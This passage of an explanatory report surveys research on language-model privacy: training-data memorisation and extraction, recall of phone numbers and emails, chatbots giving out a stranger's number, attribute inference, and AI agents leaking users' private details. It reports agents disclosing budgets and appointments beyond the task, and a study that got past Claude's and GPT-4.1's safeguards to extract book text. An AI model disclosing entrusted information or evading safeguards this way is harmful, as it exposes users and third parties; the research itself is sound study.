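The model completed 7.54% of the 10-token endings from its training data. The false-positive rate, which the researchers estimated from the controls, was 1.84%. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. For 50-token endings, the model's success rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The only control the model completed at that length turned out to contain text from the training data.

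Longer endings produced fewer matches but better evidence of memorisation. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding, they set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. After subtracting false positives, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token endings to memorisation, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings.

Length matters in these tests only because long passages are hard to guess, so a short string can also be evidence of memorisation if it is hard to guess. Ten tokens of an encyclopedia may only complete a date or a stock phrase, but the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion. A phone number can therefore be strong evidence, provided that the prompt does not reveal most of it. An email address is weaker evidence because it often contains its owner's name.

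A matched comparison is less reliable when the controls differ from the text being tested, and some texts have no close match. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the existing ones, so researchers would have to use other detective fiction and accept a weaker conclusion. A candidate that falls below the threshold may still be in the weights, because a different prompt might raise its score. The method limits false alarms but does not estimate how much a model has memorised in total.

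### Memorised but practically out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books with one that the same author published after the model's training data ended. They set the threshold for each of the four at the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works.

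By this standard, memorised passages covered 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The probability thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ is evidence of memorisation, because comparable new prose is far less likely. But a 95% chance of producing a passage with that probability would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

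The researchers therefore propose that text should count as "extractable memorization" only if it scores above the matched threshold and the model is nearly certain to reproduce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable, or 18.7% if small differences were allowed.

The distinction also matters for personal data. Suppose a model gives someone's ten-digit number a probability of one in a million. That is 10,000 times the probability of a random guess, so the model has retained something about the number. But a stranger would need about three million attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it, and would have to pick it out from millions of wrong numbers. Researchers don't have this problem because they already know the right answer. A high extraction rate in a test can therefore overstate what a stranger could learn, especially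 if the model produces the right answer only occasionally.

### Personal details

In an early search for personal data in a language model, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, 2021) generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2 rather than starting from known documents. They selected 1,800 samples to which the model assigned suspiciously high probabilities, and 604 of these contained text copied from the training data. That is a third of the selected samples and 0.1% of all those generated. The overall share may be higher because the researchers did not inspect the rest.

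About 13% of the 604 memorised passages contained names or contact details of people or companies. In one case the model gave a man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the researchers could find on only six web pages. This showed that rare personal details could be extracted, but the search was not designed to estimate how often extraction would succeed for a given person.

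In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested how many personal details from the training data a model could complete. They searched the Pile, a public collection of text, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), then checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They gave models from the Pythia family, which trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. With greedy decoding, Pythia-6.9b completed 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%.

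The 13.6% figure does not describe the Pile as a whole. The researchers checked equal numbers of detections for each type of item, but the Pile contains about 40 times as many email addresses as phone numbers. More importantly, they had no controls from outside the training data. Pythia was about five times as likely to get a phone number's area code right as the whole number, and a model can often guess an area code from a mention of a city.

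In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected that such clues explained most of the apparent recall. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the training data of the mGPT models, then gave the models the 100 tokens that came before each address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

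They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their basic measure is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. For example, if a page lists a fax number just before a phone number and only the last digit differs, the overlap is about 0.9. For email addresses, overlap averaged 0.90 when the largest model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. On prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recall of email addresses was almost zero. Every correctly completed phone number came from a prompt with high overlap, and many of those prompts contained a nearly identical number.

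When the researchers gave a model only a person's name and asked for an email address, about 80% of the correct answers were at common public domains, mainly Gmail, and closely followed the name. In another test, models could complete addresses they had never trained on if the clues were strong enough. A correct completion is therefore not evidence that a model memorised the address.

These results don't establish that the models had memorised almost nothing. Web pages usually name a person before giving an email address that contains the name, so excluding prompts with such clues also excludes many ordinary addresses, some of which a model may have memorised. Clues could account for nearly all the successes, but the results can't confirm that they did. The mGPT models also divide their capacity among dozens of languages, which may leave less room for details from any one of them.

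*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) used a different control and found much more leakage. The study gave Pythia models the text just before an email address or phone number in each of 500 documents from the Pile. Each model had 32 attempts. Maricato then repeated the test with unrelated text, and counted a success only if the model produced the detail after the real text and not after the unrelated text. This excluded addresses so common that the model might output them anywhere. By this standard, Pythia-6.9B disclosed the details in 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 35.8% for code and configuration files and 12.1% for prose.

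| Study | Largest model tested | Attempts per item | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9b | 1 | 19.6% | 3–5% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B | 1 | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Maricato | Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 21.3% | 9.5% |

Maricato's control does not answer the objection about clues, because if the real preceding text contains the owner's name and employer, removing it also removes the information from which a model could guess the address. Luo and colleagues found that when the prompt contains strong clues, models can reproduce a detail even if its document was not in the training data, although Maricato argues that a model could not do this by chance. Guessing from a name is less likely to explain the phone numbers, though a similar number earlier in the document could still explain some of them.

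An experiment could reconcile the two studies by combining their methods, comparing documents inside and outside the training data that contained equally strong clues to the missing detail. Until then, it is reasonable to treat rates of 10–20% as upper estimates of the share of these details that Pythia had memorised and could reproduce under the same conditions. The rates still measure a form of disclosure, because the model reveals an address whether it recalls it or guesses it correctly. However, a person who already has the preceding text may learn little from a correct guess.

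### Books and alignment data

Most research on personal details uses open models such as Pythia, whose training data anyone can inspect. The strongest evidence from commercial products concerns books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four production models short openings from well-known books and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only long stretches of text that matched the original almost word for word. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to circumvent safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok.

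These are the best results for one book, and the researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking. They also mainly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised by another model. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. Even so, lucky guesses could not explain the recovery of nearly a whole novel. The results show that commercial models can contain very long passages and that the safeguards of the time did not reliably prevent their extraction.

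Models can also reproduce examples that developers prepared specially for training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for alignment data, the targeted examples that teach a model to follow instructions, behave safely or solve mathematical problems. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared each with the nearest of the 939,000 examples in the model's fine-tuning data. Many were nearly the same in meaning but not in wording. One sample repeated a mathematical question with different multiple-choice options. Its similarity score was 0.70 when the researchers compared characters, too low to count as a match under a common standard, but 0.99 when they compared meaning. They estimate that matching characters would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

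The researchers also trained a new model on about 930,000 of the generated examples. It came close to the original on most benchmarks but was noticeably worse at following instructions. A different model reproduced some questions from its reinforcement learning exactly. This surprised the researchers because that type of training rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to predict the questions.

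However, Barbero and colleagues chose their cut-off for similarity by looking at examples, without a matched set of controls, so some of the similar samples could be typical exercises that the model composed afresh. The technique also requires control over the input format, which closed services do not normally give their users. A match in meaning is much more useful to a competitor who wants training examples than to someone looking for a phone number. It could still expose a person if the training data included private conversations, since the gist of a medical problem can be sensitive whatever the wording.

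### Is verbatim recall an overrated threat?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have overstated the privacy threat from models reproducing their pre-training data, the text from the first and largest stage of training. They write that recall of text that appeared fewer than four times does not pose a significant risk. Developers usually train on huge, varied collections and repeat them few times, which reduces each document's influence, and much of the text is already public. By their count, 48.4% of the privacy papers they reviewed dealt with training data leakage, which they consider a poor use of research effort. But they consider the risk real and understudied in fine-tuning and other later training, where datasets are smaller and developers often repeat them.

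The best evidence for their view comes from studies that count how often text is repeated in the training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried to extract Enron email addresses from models that had trained on them as part of the Pile. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once (about 0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (27%). *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports the same pattern for longer text. Models given the start of a document reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.9% of the time if the text occurred once in the training data and 48.5% if it occurred at least ten times, though the second figure rests on only 26 prompts.

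Experiments also support the claim about dilution. *Hubble* (2025) presents models trained on collections of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with biographies, book passages and other test material inserted. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the whole collection. A password that appeared once in the smaller collection was memorised more strongly than the same password appearing once in the larger one.

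But many personal details appear repeatedly online. The phone number of a company's press officer or an estate agent may be on hundreds of pages, and data brokers republish the details of people who never sought publicity. Mireshghallah and Li's own paper reports that a December 2024 archive of web pages, of a kind developers use for training, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, and that 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

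Counting documents can also understate how often a model encounters a detail. Researchers call a string "k-eidetic memorized" if someone can extract it and it appears in at most k training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that a low k is more worrying because it picks out things like a private person's name and number instead of common phrases. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-2 could produce usernames that appeared in only two places on the web, both leaked chat logs. But a chat log repeats its participants' names on many lines, so a string found in very few documents can still appear often in training.

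By the standard of contextual integrity, a model could breach someone's privacy by repeating details that anyone could have found with a search engine. Wallace and colleagues point out that the man whose details GPT-2 recited had published them for a particular purpose, and that a customer service chatbot might give them out in a very different setting. GPT-2 also put real names into invented stories, one of which attributed a murder to a man who was actually the victim of another crime.

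A low rate can still affect many people. Three addresses in 1,806 would be about 1,700 in every million, though an estimate from three cases is very uncertain. It may also overestimate memorisation, because company email addresses tend to follow a regular pattern, so a model can guess some it hasn't memorised.

The book results are weak evidence about whether short details can be extracted. *Harry Potter* is one of the most widely copied and quoted novels in the world, so a model trained on web text will have processed many parts of it repeatedly. Its recovery is almost no evidence that a model would reproduce a phone number that appeared on one page. Most other books were recovered poorly, but that does not show that short details are safe. Maricato found that when Pythia models continued ordinary prose, they recovered hardly more of the real text for training documents than for documents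 outside the training data. Yet the largest model still completed 12.1% of the email addresses and phone numbers in prose. A short string needs far fewer correct tokens in a row, and it may have been copied to places where the surrounding text was not.

Mireshghallah and Li are probably right about details that appeared once or twice in a very large body of training text. Their claim does not extend to details that appeared dozens of times, for which the measured risk is more than a hundred times higher. It also covers a shrinking part of the training data. They report that by September 2025 all the major chatbot providers trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, and any of those conversations that go into later training fall under an exception they make to their own claim.

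None of the studies that measured recall of personal details tested a current commercial model. Pythia dates from 2023 and has no safety training, whereas commercial systems are trained to refuse many requests for private information. Commercial systems are also generally much larger, and larger models tend to memorise more. Outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is stronger, because a matched comparison requires text that was certainly not in the training data, and the companies do not publish what their training data contained.

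## How does a chatbot come to expose a person in ordinary use?

Researchers who test extraction already know the right answer, and they usually give the model the words that came before it. Someone using a chatbot in the ordinary way asks for a pharmacy's phone number, or a person's, and often can't tell where the reply came from. There are four routes by which a chatbot can expose someone:

- Recall: the model memorised the detail in training and reproduces it.
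- Retrieval: the chatbot searches the web while answering, finds a page that contains the detail and repeats it.
- Chance: the model makes up a number in the right format, and the number happens to belong to someone.
- Inference: the model works out a private fact from harmless ones, such as a person's native language from their name.

Recall depends on memorisation, but retrieval supplies the detail through the model's context, so a chatbot can repeat something that appeared online long after its training ended.

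### Telling the routes apart

Retrieval is the easiest route to check. Many chatbots link to the pages they used, and the company that runs the chatbot can look up whether it performed a search. If the model gives the same detail with web search turned off, it did not need the search. If the detail fails to reappear, the evidence is weaker, because the detail may have dropped down the search rankings. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that a chatbot with web access can answer the same prompt differently depending on what the search returns and how it ranks the results.

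If the chatbot didn't search for the answer, a correct phone number for a named person suggests that the model recalled it from its training data, unless the conversation contained a similar number. A wrong number doesn't rule out recall, because a model can memorise a number and attach it to the wrong name.

A chatbot can expose someone even when its answer is wrong. If half the phone numbers in a range are in use, about half of the numbers it invents in that range will belong to someone.

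Inference works best for facts with few possible values. A name can be a good clue to someone's native language, but it gives no clue to a string of random digits.

### A phone number from a public document

Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him an old address and a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, with a note that it could not verify whether the number was still active. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) traces both to a PDF of a records request he sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016.

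ChatGPT probably found the number and address through a search. Novak describes it as doing one, and both details were together in one obscure document. But he doesn't report repeating the test with search turned off, and the document, a public PDF, could also have been in the training data, so ChatGPT could have recalled them instead.

The document was already public, but a stranger would have had to find it, and ChatGPT removed most of that effort. Novak had presumably given his number so that officials could contact him about his request, not to make it available to anyone who asked.

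When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak, in the Los Angeles area. A search by name can therefore expose someone the user was not asking about.

The other chatbots were more cautious. Grok and Claude refused to give the number even when he invented reasons for needing it. Perplexity also refused, but gave out his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini refused and suggested two email addresses he had made public. But when he gave Gemini a phone number and asked whose it was, it correctly named him, which the other chatbots would not do. He shares that number freely, so the answer did him no harm. One person's informal test can't rank these products, but it suggests that a chatbot's rules about when to repeat personal details matter as well as what it can find.

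Retrieval can also spread planted numbers. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, who says that Google's AI summaries have displayed fake customer service numbers that scammers had put online. She also says that Meta's assistant in WhatsApp has given out a private individual's number in place of a company's. She describes the Meta case only briefly and does not say which route was responsible.

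### One man's number for many businesses

Novak was responding to Eileen Guo's May 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. By his account, one of Guo's cases was a software developer in Israel who began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. The article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Novak's account has too few details to determine whether Gemini recalled the developer's number, retrieved it or produced it by chance.

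A similar case in Spain is better documented. In August 2026 an angry woman messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order placed with an online pharmacy eight days earlier. He replied that he was a private individual. She apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's.

In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that Fernando received at least eight misdirected messages and calls between August and October. One woman asked about a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. A man looking for a used mountain bike included his height and budget. Other people called about a mango order in Toledo and about where to take a car for cleaning. Where Fernando could confirm the source of his number, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT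 had given it to a Russian man trying to contact a restaurant about a job as a cook.

The chatbots apparently gave out Fernando's number without his name, so the harm to him was mainly the interruptions and not knowing who would get the number next. The woman who asked about the treatment revealed much more about herself when she sent her name, photograph and medical problem to a stranger, presumably because a chatbot had given her the wrong number.

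There are two main explanations for why the models gave out Fernando's number. He has used it since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him. If so, *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) explains, the number could have appeared in old business directories, web pages or documents. Petrini considers it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers that appear next to businesses on certain pages. They could recall the numbers if the pages were in their training data, or retrieve them if the pages are still online.

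José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested instead that the models may have generated the phone number without taking it from a business record. Language models do not produce digits perfectly at random, so some sequences can recur, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), which summarises the original report in El País.

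Chance could hardly explain the case without some bias of this kind. If the models picked evenly from 100 million possible mobile numbers, about 40 million people would have had to contact an invented number in those three months before one would expect even one number to receive eight contacts. Even if chatbots were responsible for only four of the eight, more than two million people would have had to contact an invented number.

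A company that once had the number might explain calls for a pharmacy, but not calls for a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant as well. To explain them all, the number would have to come from something connected with many businesses, such as a directory's contact line.

On the other hand, models from two different companies gave out the same number. This is easier to explain if both used the same web pages than if both happened to tend to produce the same digits. But this comparison relies on a single incident with ChatGPT, and the two companies' models may share some tendencies because they were trained on similar text.

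An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, which makes it less likely that the number came from a page that is still online. The models could have trained on a page that has since disappeared.

Google told El País that the problem was a possible hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Giving Fernando's number as a pharmacy's is a hallucination whether the model took the digits from an old directory or made them up, so Google's answer doesn't establish where the number came from.

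Both explanations could be partly right. If the number often appeared in training data near phrases like "contact us on WhatsApp", a model might have learned to give it as a default for any shop.

One way to investigate would be to turn web search off and ask the same version of Gemini Flash, many times, for the numbers of real businesses and of invented ones. No web page could list a number for a business that does not exist. The two explanations predict different results:

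| What to check | If the number came from an old listing | If the model favours the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about invented businesses | The number appears rarely, mainly for businesses similar to the earlier owner | The number appears about as often as for real businesses |
| Numbers that differ by one digit | They appear much less often | Some of them also appear unusually often |
| Training data and archived web pages | They contain the number next to a business | They need not contain the number |

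A search of the training data would be the most informative check. If the number was not there, and company records showed that Gemini had not searched the web, the model must have made it up. If the number was there and also came up for invented businesses, that would support the combined explanation. Only Google and OpenAI can search everything their models trained on, though anyone can look through public web archives. Elia writes that the cause remains undetermined. The cause would affect what Fernando could ask the companies to do, since there may be no record to delete if a model made up the number.

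These cases don't show how common such exposure is. Fernando learned the cause only because a customer sent him a screenshot, and many people who get a call meant for a pharmacy probably assume the caller misdialled, so the problem may look rarer than it is. But journalists choose striking cases and rarely report the times a chatbot gives the right number for a restaurant, which could make the problem look more common. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of requests for phone numbers and a way to check who owns each number in the answers.

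### What models associate with a name

Researchers running an audit can choose their subjects systematically. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini Flash 2.0, on 50 kinds of personal detail. They used the names of 100 famous people and 100 names invented by recombining common first and last names.

Commercial chatbot services report probabilities only for text the model itself writes, if they report them at all, so the researchers could not directly measure the probability a model assigned to a given statement about a person. Instead, they gave each model sentences with a cut-off ending, such as "Jane Doe's occupation is pa", and told it to output the corrected last word. They repeated this with up to five wordings and with about 20 random two-character beginnings for the last word in place of the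 real one. They then calculated a confidence score, which is high when a model's answers converge on one value.

Confidence was generally higher for famous people than for invented ones, as expected if the models had learned something about the famous ones. The commercial models were also more accurate than the small open ones. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47 on F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true facts it finds. The weakest model scored 0.16. Staufer and colleagues report that when commercial models named a public figure's religion, party membership or sexual orientation, often more than 80% of the answers were correct.

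A confident answer was not always right. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked about handedness and "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, when asked about a phone number. This supports Hernández-Orallo's general point that models default to certain answers when they lack information. It only weakly supports his explanation of Fernando's case, because a dialling code is much shorter and more common than a complete mobile number.

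Staufer and colleagues also report on 303 adults from 19 EU countries who tested their own names on GPT-4o. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 details. Its accuracy was 94.4% for sex or gender, 82.9% for sexual orientation, 77.8% for native language and 74.3% for eye colour. Across all the details that participants chose to test, its accuracy averaged 45%.

These figures probably overstate what GPT-4o had learned about the participants. The prompts included the first two characters of the true answer, and for eye colour, "bl" leaves little except "blue". The researchers argue that the model was not just guessing the most common value, since it remained accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes, but the hint alone would rule out brown. They adjusted the scores by comparing each answer with what the model predicted for an unnamed person, which should reduce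 the advantage from the hint but may not remove it. Common values can also inflate the scores, since anyone who guessed that every participant was heterosexual would presumably be right most of the time.

Names were probably another source of clues. GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for the others. Staufer and colleagues accept that it is impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether the model recalled an answer, inferred it from such clues or guessed it. Correctly giving a famous person's full date of birth is better evidence of recall, because a blind guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. The two-character hint makes a correct guess more likely, but it is still difficult.

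The audit provides little evidence about the details that worry people most. In a separate survey of 155 people, participants were most concerned that a model might produce their phone number, medical conditions or place of residence. But fewer than 3% of those who used the tool tested their phone number or a medical condition, perhaps because people were reluctant to enter such information. Participants saw no privacy violation in 87% of the outputs, although 72% wanted to be able to correct or erase what a model generated about them.

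### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model can also infer private facts from what a person has written, without knowing their name. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) first tested this at scale in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a writer never names their city but complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

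The researchers had worked out the correct answers by reading the comments themselves, so the test does not show that models can infer things that careful people cannot. But using a model takes less effort, and the researchers estimated that it could do the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Someone who would never spend hours studying a stranger's posts might paste them into a chatbot and ask who wrote them.

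Inferred attributes can identify an anonymous author in combination, even if none would alone. Suppose a model infers that a writer lives in a city of a million people, has a job shared by one resident in 500, and belongs to an age group that includes one in 15. If those attributes are independent, only about 130 people fit all three. A few more clues, such as a hobby or a former employer, might leave only one. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks when language models gather scattered public information about a person.

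A chatbot may be more likely to correctly guess a private person's age or nationality than to recall their phone number. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models can infer demographic attributes from word choice, phrasing and topics, but have limited ability to reconstruct unique details about people who rarely appear in their training data.

An incorrect guess can also do harm. Staufer and Morehouse found that the default answers included "bisexual" for sexual orientation, so a model could describe someone that way without any evidence about them. Staufer and colleagues argue that the harm often comes from attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is true. A phone number invented by a chatbot affects whoever owns it, but a false claim about someone's sexuality affects the person the user asked about, who may never learn of it.

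## Why do AI agents pass on information they were trusted with?

When a chatbot gives out a stranger's phone number, the number usually comes from its training data or the web. An agent can also disclose information its user has trusted it with, such as emails, files and calendar entries. Most of its tasks require it to share some of that material, so it has to work out which parts the recipient should have.

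### From the mailbox to the message

Suppose a tenant gives an agent access to her whole mailbox and asks it to write to her landlord to report a broken boiler and propose renewing the lease for a year at the current rent. The landlord needs to know what is wrong with the boiler, when a plumber can come and what terms she wants. But the mailbox also contains a message telling her sister she could afford another $150 a month, a letter about possible job cuts at her office, and a clinic's confirmation of a Thursday appointment.

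The agent starts by searching for "rent", which brings up the lease but also the tenant's message to her sister. A search for days when she will be at home brings up her clinic appointment. All of this goes into the model's context, and nothing in the text marks which parts the landlord is allowed to know.

The model then has to decide what is relevant to the task, and nearly everything is, including facts it would be wrong to share. The possible job cuts explain why she wants only a one-year lease, and the appointment explains why the plumber can't come on Thursday.

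Finally, the model writes the message. It could say that she is unavailable on Thursday, or that she has a clinic appointment. It could propose the current rent, or add that she could pay $150 more but would prefer not to. In each case, the second version harms her, though it is fuller and perhaps friendlier.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks of this kind, including negotiations, complaints and applications. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. The researchers measured leakage by asking a second model, which had no access to the user's private details, to reconstruct them from each reply. The score is the share of private facts the second model could recover, with more weight on the more damaging ones. It averaged 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19.3% for GPT-5.5 and 57.7% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Some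 models that the researchers trained to leak less still leaked at times, typically because they added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

The four main possible explanations for such leaks are that the agent can read more than the task requires, that its training rewarded finished tasks and full answers, that the model loses track of who will read the message, or that the leak happened by chance on that run.

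### Access to more than the task needs

An agent cannot quote the message to the sister if it never opens it. Experiments can show how agents come to read too much and how much the extra material raises the risk of disclosure.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) lists several forms of excessive reading. An agent may open a file because its name suggests sensitive contents, request every field in a record when it needs only some of them, or fetch records from outside the relevant period. The tenant's agent would do the last of these if it searched five years of mail for messages about a boiler that broke last week.

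An agent can also disclose more than necessary when it searches for a missing detail. In the *GapLeak* tests, agents worked from a summary that either contained every detail the form required or lacked one. On a product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing unnecessary when the summary was complete. When a detail was missing, its score for unnecessary disclosure, which combines the number and sensitivity of the items disclosed, rose to 58.1%. The effect varied by task. On a job application, three of the six models made up an email address in every run instead of searching for the real one, so they disclosed nothing extra. On a travel booking, several models disclosed more with the complete summary. The websites in these comparisons also encouraged users to add optional details, so the results do not show how a missing detail would affect disclosure on a form without that encouragement.

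Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, simulated office tasks in which an agent searches emails, chats and documents and then writes to someone. In the standard version, the agent can find four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not have. In tests of GPT-5, they varied the number of each kind from one to twelve. As the number grew, more of GPT-5's messages disclosed at least one sensitive item, and it left out more of what the recipient needed. However, it disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items.

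These results are compatible because an agent with more sensitive items has more opportunities to leak one. Suppose the risk for each item fell from 10% to 5% as the number of sensitive items rose from one to twelve. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would still rise from 10% to 46%. Giving an agent access to a whole mailbox could therefore be dangerous even if it handles each email fairly carefully.

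Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, investigated whether the layout of the screen was to blame. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, uses a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other applications. An agent might pick up a private item simply because it appears next to the one it needs. The researchers therefore compared agents that received a screenshot and a text description of the screen with agents that received only the text. Removing the screenshot made no detectable difference:

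| Model | Leakage with screenshot and text | Leakage with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 22.2% | 20.4% |

Agents that received only screenshots could not navigate well enough to finish their tasks, so they have no meaningful leakage rate.

Goel and Gurevych conclude that the main cause is the dense mixture of content from different applications, rather than its visual layout. Their experiment supports the claim about layout, though with at most 22 usable runs per condition it could have missed a moderate effect. It does not test the claim about content, because the agents could reach the same information in every condition. A direct test would give an agent the landlord task once with the whole mailbox and once with only the emails about the flat. The closest existing evidence is the CI-Work result that extra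 sensitive material makes a leak somewhere in the message more likely.

### Training for helpfulness

The best evidence that training can cause leakage is a controlled experiment by Goel, Emde and colleagues in *Privacy Collapse* (2026). They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant and gave each one two equally useful responses. In one set, the assistant used any accessible information that seemed relevant, while in the other it asked the user before looking in emails or files. Neither set contained a privacy violation, since a personal assistant may reasonably use its employer's files.

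The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set and tested them on PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark of 493 scenarios in which a model has to choose whether to share something. Relative to the original models, accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% after training on the set in which the assistant took information without asking, but by less than 1.5% after training on the set in which it asked first. The models trained on the first set had apparently learned a general habit of treating whatever they could read as available for use.

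Ordinary training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Accuracy fell by 20–24% after fine-tuning on conversations about emotional experiences and by 17–19% after fine-tuning on customer support. Training on computer code that printed its internal variables reduced it by about a fifth, although the code had nothing to do with people. Training on school mathematics problems reduced it by only 1.7%. The models trained on emotional conversations and customer support did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and of refusing harmful tasks, so a company that ran only those tests would not notice the drop in accuracy.

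This experiment does not establish why commercial agents leak information. Goel and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, whereas developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a finished task. The harmful examples also taught models to use information without asking, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for finishing tasks or giving full answers.

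The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes agents leak more is limited and mixed. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics to test whether general ability carries over to protecting a user's interests. Reinforcement learning on school problems worsened the model's combined score for usefulness and leakage. A different training process that ended with reinforcement learning on harder problems slightly improved it. Nobody in these studies rewarded an agent for completing office tasks and then measured whether it leaked more, so the idea that such rewards increase leaks remains a conjecture.

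Comparisons between existing models support the conjecture only weakly. In CI-Work, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to disclose more of the sensitive information (correlation about 0.4). Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, but Fu and colleagues suggest that the smaller ones may have leaked less only because they missed sensitive details in long documents. In AgentCIBench, the correlation between usefulness and leakage was 0.49 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Claude Opus 4.7 was among the more useful agents in that benchmark and leaked the least, so more useful agents don't always leak more.

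*ToolMinimize* (2026) also attributes this to helpfulness. It tested three models on 20 tasks and found that 81–88% of their tool calls contained at least one unnecessary piece of personal data. The tenant's agent would do this if it pasted a whole email into a translation service when it needed only one sentence translated. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures show how common the behaviour is, but not what causes it.

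The user's wording can also make leaks more likely. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5 leaked substantially more when they asked it to be thorough and concrete. Another set of instructions, which pointed the agent to specific sources, nearly doubled the rate of violations. The second result is less informative, because the instructions can call for the disclosure themselves. In the researchers' example, a manager asks for feedback on a colleague's code and tells the agent to mention that the colleague's promotion may be delayed. An agent that includes this is following an order, even if the order is unwise. The tenant might make a request more like the first one, by telling her agent to give the landlord "the full picture".

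### Losing track of the recipient

The message that mentions the clinic and the extra $150 would be a good summary for the tenant herself, so perhaps the model writes as though she were the reader.

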